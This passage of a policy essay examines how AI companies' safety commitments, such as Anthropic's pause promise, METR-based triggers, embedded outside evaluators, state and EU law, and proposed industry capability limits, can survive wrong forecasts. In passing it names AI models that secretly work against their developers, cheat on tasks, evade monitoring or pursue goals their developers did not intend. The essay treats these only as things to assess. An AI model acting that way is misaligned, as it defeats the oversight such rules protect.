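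Kydland and Prescott set this out with two periods. A policymaker chooses policies π₁ and π₂, and other people make decisions x₁ and x₂. The first decision, x₁, depends partly on what people expect π₂ to be. S measures how good the result is for society. When the second period arrives, x₁ is already in the past, so the policymaker chooses π₂ to satisfy

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

Someone choosing the whole plan at the start would add another term to the left-hand side:

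∂x₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁).

This is the value of what people do early because they expect the later policy. Unless it is zero, the best plan differs from the best later decision, even if the policymaker is far-sighted, honest and right about the future.

An invented example shows how this could apply to Anthropic's promise to pause. Suppose that a pause would do the world 10 units of harm, because careless rivals would take the lead, and that going ahead without proper safeguards would do 6. If staff believe the company will pause when safeguards are late, they work hard enough to have a 90 percent chance of being ready in time. Otherwise the chance is 50 percent. The expected harm is then 1 unit if staff believe the promise (10 percent of 10) and 3 units without a promise (50 percent of 6). But once the safeguards are late, pausing does more harm than going ahead, so a company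 that cares only about the world's welfare would break its promise, and staff who foresee this have less reason to hurry.

Karnofsky instead thinks unilateral promises to pause were never a good idea, even when Anthropic made them. His evidence from ASL-3 fits the model. He believes the policy got Anthropic to resist jailbreaks better than it otherwise would have, which is the early benefit that Kydland and Prescott describe. His evidence from ASL-4 fits his own view, because the goals were so daunting that the urgency disappeared. In the invented example, if hard work raised the chance of being ready only to 60 percent, a promise that Anthropic kept would have an expected loss of 4, and making no promise would be better from the start. A kept promise breaks even with no promise at 70 percent.

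The forecast matters here because a company with twenty years to prepare might well pass that point, while one with two years might have no chance. Faster progress can therefore mean a promise is no longer worth making, and can also tempt the company to break it sooner.

The model assumes a policymaker who wants what is best for society, which is a generous description of a company. Executives and investors also wanted returns, which grew with every advance. A company that breaks a promise for profit can give the same explanation as one that breaks it for the public good. Outsiders cannot easily test Anthropic's argument, which thezvi summarizes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* as the claim that, given competition, blindly keeping such a principle would not make the world safer.

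Outside observers Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to keep its promise to pause, and they point out that the policy had always had an exception in a footnote. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version applied more broadly, to any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic therefore already had an exception much like the one OpenAI adopted in 2025, but it rewrote the policy rather than wait to use it. Karnofsky feared that invoking the exception would alarm nobody and would teach other developers that they could drop such commitments once they became inconvenient.

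Anthropic's early rewrite of its policy may have taught people to rely less on such promises. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and they report that some people now trust Anthropic's promises less. In Kydland and Prescott's account, the problem arises because nothing makes later decision-makers consider how their choice affects what people did earlier, when they were relying on the promise. Damage to its reputation makes a company consider some of that effect, but this was not enough to keep Anthropic's promise in place in February 2026.

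## Writing rules that survive a wrong forecast

A better forecast might not have saved Anthropic's promise to pause, but drafters can write rules that do less damage when the forecast behind them is wrong. Planners in other fields have worked on this problem for decades. In 2003, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the research institute RAND described "deep uncertainty", in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely each outcome is, or how to value the outcomes. AGI fits this description, since the experts surveyed in spring 2026 expect it around 2050 and Shane Legg expects a version of it by 2028. The RAND researchers advised testing a plan against many possible futures to find the ones in which it fails, instead of choosing the best plan for the most likely future.

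### Conditions instead of dates

If-then commitments fit this advice because they take effect when a model has a certain capability, whatever the date. Karnofsky promoted them in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, using the example of a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure users couldn't easily get that help. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for similar commitments in *Science* the same year. People who disagree about when such a model will exist can still agree on what its developer should do, and developers have to do little under the rule until the danger appears.

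Forecast dates can go wrong quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a forecast she made on January 14, 2026. The best model at the time succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert five hours, and she expected that task length to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated 12 hours for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra wrote that her software forecasts already felt "much too conservative". A company that had used her forecast to schedule new safeguards for December would have had to reconsider the schedule after seven weeks.

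But someone has to measure whether a condition has been met, and the same post shows how imprecise the measurements are. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for the length of task Opus 4.6 could manage ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the model could already do most of the tasks in the test. In January, METR (2026) had estimated that this length had doubled every 131 days since 2023 for the best models. At that pace, getting from 5.3 to 66 hours takes almost 16 months. If a company had promised new safeguards at 24 hours, it could have claimed in March that the model was well below the threshold, a critic could have claimed it was well above, and the data would not have settled the argument. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

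A rule can deal with this by stating what happens when the result is unclear. For example, it could require the company to act as soon as the top of the interval reaches 24 hours. With an interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, the company would act when its central estimate was about 4.4 hours, more than ten months early at METR's pace. Acting that early is a burden, but it gives the company a reason to pay for better tests, because a narrower interval would let it act later. OpenAI and Anthropic have both applied stricter safeguards to models they could not show were below a threshold, so companies will sometimes accept this burden.

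### Safeguards that take time to build

The condition that calls for a safeguard can also be met before the safeguard is ready. Flood planners avoid this by deciding early enough to leave time for construction. London's Thames Estuary 2100 plan ties decisions about new defenses to the observed rise in sea level. A new barrier takes decades to plan and build, so the authorities have to decide on one long before the old barrier becomes inadequate. If the sea rises faster than expected, they decide sooner.

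The same calculation works for AI. If a safeguard takes *L* months to design and install, and the relevant capability doubles every *d* months, work has to start when the capability reaches 1/2^(*L*/*d*) of the level that requires the safeguard. For a safeguard that takes a year, this is about 30 percent of that level if the capability doubles every seven months, 14 percent if every 131 days, and 12.5 percent if every four months. At 14 percent the danger still looks remote, and few managers will want to spend money on the safeguard, which is a good reason to make the early work compulsory.

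Hassabis objected that people who draw lines years in advance will probably draw them in the wrong places. This is a serious objection to specifying methods early, because nobody in 2023 could have designed the system that monitored Astra. But drafters can decide in advance what a safeguard must achieve, who judges whether it does, and what the company must stop doing if the safeguard is late. OpenAI's 2025 framework included only the last of these for Critical models, and that was enough to make OpenAI bear the consequences of delay.

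A standard for results has a different weakness, which Karnofsky saw in Anthropic's higher safety levels. Staff stop treating the standard as urgent if they think they cannot possibly meet it in time. Comparing *L* with the time left would at least expose the problem early. A company that learns it needs four years when it has two can look for help from governments or other companies, or admit that it cannot keep the promise, before it has a finished model waiting for release.

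### Reviews that follow progress

Companies also need to check whether their thresholds and safeguards still make sense. If a capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) between reviews that are *T* months apart:

| Doubling time | Growth between yearly reviews | Between six-monthly reviews | Between quarterly reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months, roughly the pace from 2019 through 2025 | 3.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
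| 131 days, METR's January 2026 estimate | 6.9-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.7-fold |

The time each review takes makes matters worse. If a company needs three months to finish each yearly review, it is relying on a 15-month-old assessment just before it finishes the next one. At METR's pace, the capability grows about 11-fold in that time.

One solution is to hold a review every time the measure doubles, and at least once a year, so that the drafters do not need to predict the pace of progress. If progress speeds up to a doubling every four months, the company reviews its policy three times a year. If progress slows to a doubling every two years, the yearly minimum applies, and the capability grows only 1.4-fold between reviews.

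This use of METR's measure is also easier to defend than a trigger at a fixed number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The task lengths were less reliable, and one plausible systematic error could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. At METR's pace, that would set off a fixed trigger about five months early or late, but it would not change when the measure doubles if it affected every model equally.

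Some doublings are harder than others, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Results on software tasks are also a poor guide to AI's abilities in biology, or to how much a company relies on AI for its own research. Anthropic has proposed tracking some of this directly, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. A large change in any of these would be a sensible reason for a review, even if benchmark scores had not changed.

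Research on regulation gives some grounds for pessimism. In 2010 Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen used the term "planned adaptation" for programs that commit in advance to gathering new evidence and revising their rules. They found few examples among US health, safety and environmental programs. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality standards every five years, but the agency has often been late, and outside groups have had to sue to get the reviews done.

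Frequent reviews also give a company more chances to weaken its rules. One of Anthropic's revisions in 2026, for example, made its threshold for AI research harder to meet. But a review doesn't have to end in a revision. The company could quickly publish its assessment of whether its safeguards are still adequate, and follow a slower procedure before relaxing any rules.

### Outsiders inside the company

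Outside evaluators have less reason than a company's own staff to prefer a convenient answer, but they can judge only what the company shows them. In September 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommended that developers host independent evaluators with employee-like access to their systems, staff and documents. It called for continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate problems. At METR's pace, growth between quarterly reports would be about 1.6-fold.

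Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" that month, after Anthropic had announced a similar plan. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms of two of the projects, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's plans for all four:

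| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to find and fix problems in training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and later its monitoring | METR sets the priorities within that run |
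| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December, without payment |

This is less than Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether they may see more than the contract provides. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with bad news about a manager is unlikely to call.

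OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A short trial is a reasonable way to work out how to protect trade secrets and model weights. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI deserves credit for starting voluntarily, but worries that it is retreating from Altman's pledge, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention.

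The publication rules also limit what the public will learn. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. At Anthropic, models used only internally made the acceleration of research clear. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce and Apollo can both reveal when such restrictions affect their conclusions. METR had a similar right at Anthropic, which is how readers know that Anthropic removed most of the best evidence. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. The delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could use, but it is much harder to justify for a finding that OpenAI misjudged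 a risk.

Transluce's most useful right may be its access to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce will give the committee its complete, unredacted findings and can bring disputes to it. Until now the committee has depended on OpenAI's staff for information.

Few organizations can do rigorous and secure assessments of the most advanced models, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include the leading AI companies. METR is one of the four assessors at OpenAI and has also done the main outside review at Anthropic. With so few qualified assessors, each company has some power over them, because an assessor that loses access to one company loses a large part of its work. Goodfire's position is even more awkward, because OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to press reports that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz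 thinks Goodfire's project looks a lot like contract work.

### Laws that enforce a company's own rules

An assessor can report that a company has broken its promise but cannot make the company keep it. Someone else needs the power to penalize the company for breaking it. Otherwise, a company that made the promise sincerely may still break it when keeping it no longer suits its interests, a problem known as time inconsistency.

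California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it at least once a year. A developer that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025 was more than $20 billion, or $1 million about every 26 minutes, so the fine alone would hardly discourage it from breaking a promise that was expensive to keep. The law probably has a larger effect by letting the attorney general investigate a company that breaks its promises.

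The European Union relies on a code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. Under the code, signatories define levels of risk by what models can do, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level they have already reached. They can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but must explain their assumptions. This makes a company's forecast visible without making the safeguards depend on it. Signatories must also reassess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate, whereas SB 53 sets only the yearly minimum. The code's rule is close to the combination of a trigger and a minimum schedule described above, although it is not tied to a measured rate of progress.

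Making published commitments legally binding can lead companies to promise less, because it gives them a reason to publish only what the law requires. In May, OpenAI (2026) released a Frontier Governance Framework that focuses on its obligations under California law and the EU code. The company said its Preparedness Framework would still include "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". If the new document is the one that counts under SB 53, OpenAI could break a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework without necessarily violating the law.

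OpenAI has not said that it separated the documents to avoid liability, and the legal one is broader in some respects. The legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets risk tiers for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI had dropped persuasion and nuclear threats from the Preparedness Framework's tracked risks in 2025. The EU code names the same four risks as the legal document, so the law seems to have brought the two dropped subjects back. But the legal document has no separate tier for AI self-improvement, where OpenAI's latest model is one level below Critical. Lawmakers could discourage the split by requiring companies to follow every public safety commitment they make, but some companies would respond by making fewer.

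In *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI asked for a federal framework based on the state laws, with a stronger role for CAISI, the US government's center for AI standards. A national rule would cover all American developers, which would weaken the excuse that careful companies lose to careless ones, but it would do nothing about foreign competitors. Altman addressed that gap in September, when he told the UN Security Council that common standards should let countries compare evidence and verify compliance (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026), but no system for doing so exists yet.

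### A limit that several companies share

Companies could also agree on limits without waiting for governments. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits on AI development in November 2026. Altman and Brockman took up the idea on November 30. They want "evolving limits" on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and they want companies to prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow.

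They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position *i*, its perplexity over *N* tokens is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. The expression inside the brackets is the model's *loss*, so either measure can be calculated from the other. A limit would be a minimum perplexity that no company would go below until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

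Perplexity has some advantages for this purpose. It changes smoothly, and researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage when it learns to predict text. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), perplexity has also remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete. To compare companies fairly, someone would have to test every model on the same text, which none of them was trained on, and correct for differences in how the models divide text into tokens.

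Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The most basic is that loss leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

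| Model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1's | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o's | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5's | 149 |

A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Kaplan thinks companies could also cheat, at almost no cost, by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. If they could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

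These objections are strong against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed combining it with other measurements. Kaplan would add a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Adding measures makes cheating harder but gives companies more to argue about when the results disagree. They could avoid some of those arguments by agreeing that the limit applies as soon as any one measure reaches its threshold, though this would cause more false alarms. None of the measures fully solves another problem, which Lorica takes from Anthropic's reply. Companies waiting at a limit can look for better training methods, then advance in one large jump when the limit loosens.

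Altman and Brockman left the hardest parts of their proposal open. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they do not give the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or say what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes thought the proposal was a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, because OpenAI's rivals had not yet had time to discuss it, and one of them answered within a week with data and an offer to cooperate. But the companies have not agreed to anything that would stop any of them from training its next model.

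Amodei also wants lawmakers to act. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles Amodei proposes for legislation, including embedded evaluators with employee-like access and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. A law could add the inspector and the penalty that Altman and Brockman left out.

### The cost of a rule that cannot change

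Companies find it harder to abandon an inconvenient rule if outsiders enforce it and the companies cannot easily rewrite it, but mistakes in such a rule are also harder to correct. Suppose lawmakers had fixed a limit on loss shortly before reinforcement learning became important. Companies would have had to hold back some weaker models while being allowed to release stronger ones, until lawmakers changed the law. It would also have been a mistake to make OpenAI's 2023 method for testing safeguards permanent, because it overlooked jailbreaks.

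These mistakes concern how to measure danger and how to protect against it, the parts of a rule that drafters are most likely to get wrong. A company can keep those parts in an appendix and revise them often, while making the main obligation, such as a promise not to train a model without adequate safeguards, much harder to change. Anthropic kept both in one policy that its board could amend after consulting the Trust, so the company could withdraw the promise by the same procedure it used to correct a test.

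Rules can also be designed to be easier to tighten than to loosen. A company might be free to add a safeguard overnight but have to give six months' public notice, and get an independent body's consent, before removing one. At METR's pace, capability would grow 2.6-fold during those six months, so a mistaken restriction could do considerable harm before the company could lift it. It might keep a strong cyber model away from the people who defend hospitals and power grids. The independent body would therefore need the power to suspend a rule quickly in an emergency.

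An emergency power to suspend a rule can become an easy way to avoid it. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee would be a natural choice to hold this power, since it can already stop a release. But Not For Private Gain (2026) points to early signs that the nonprofit is not exercising the oversight that the attorneys general expected. Making suspensions temporary would limit the damage from a weak committee. If each one lasted 30 days and required published reasons, the company would have to justify the exception again every month, or the original rule would return.
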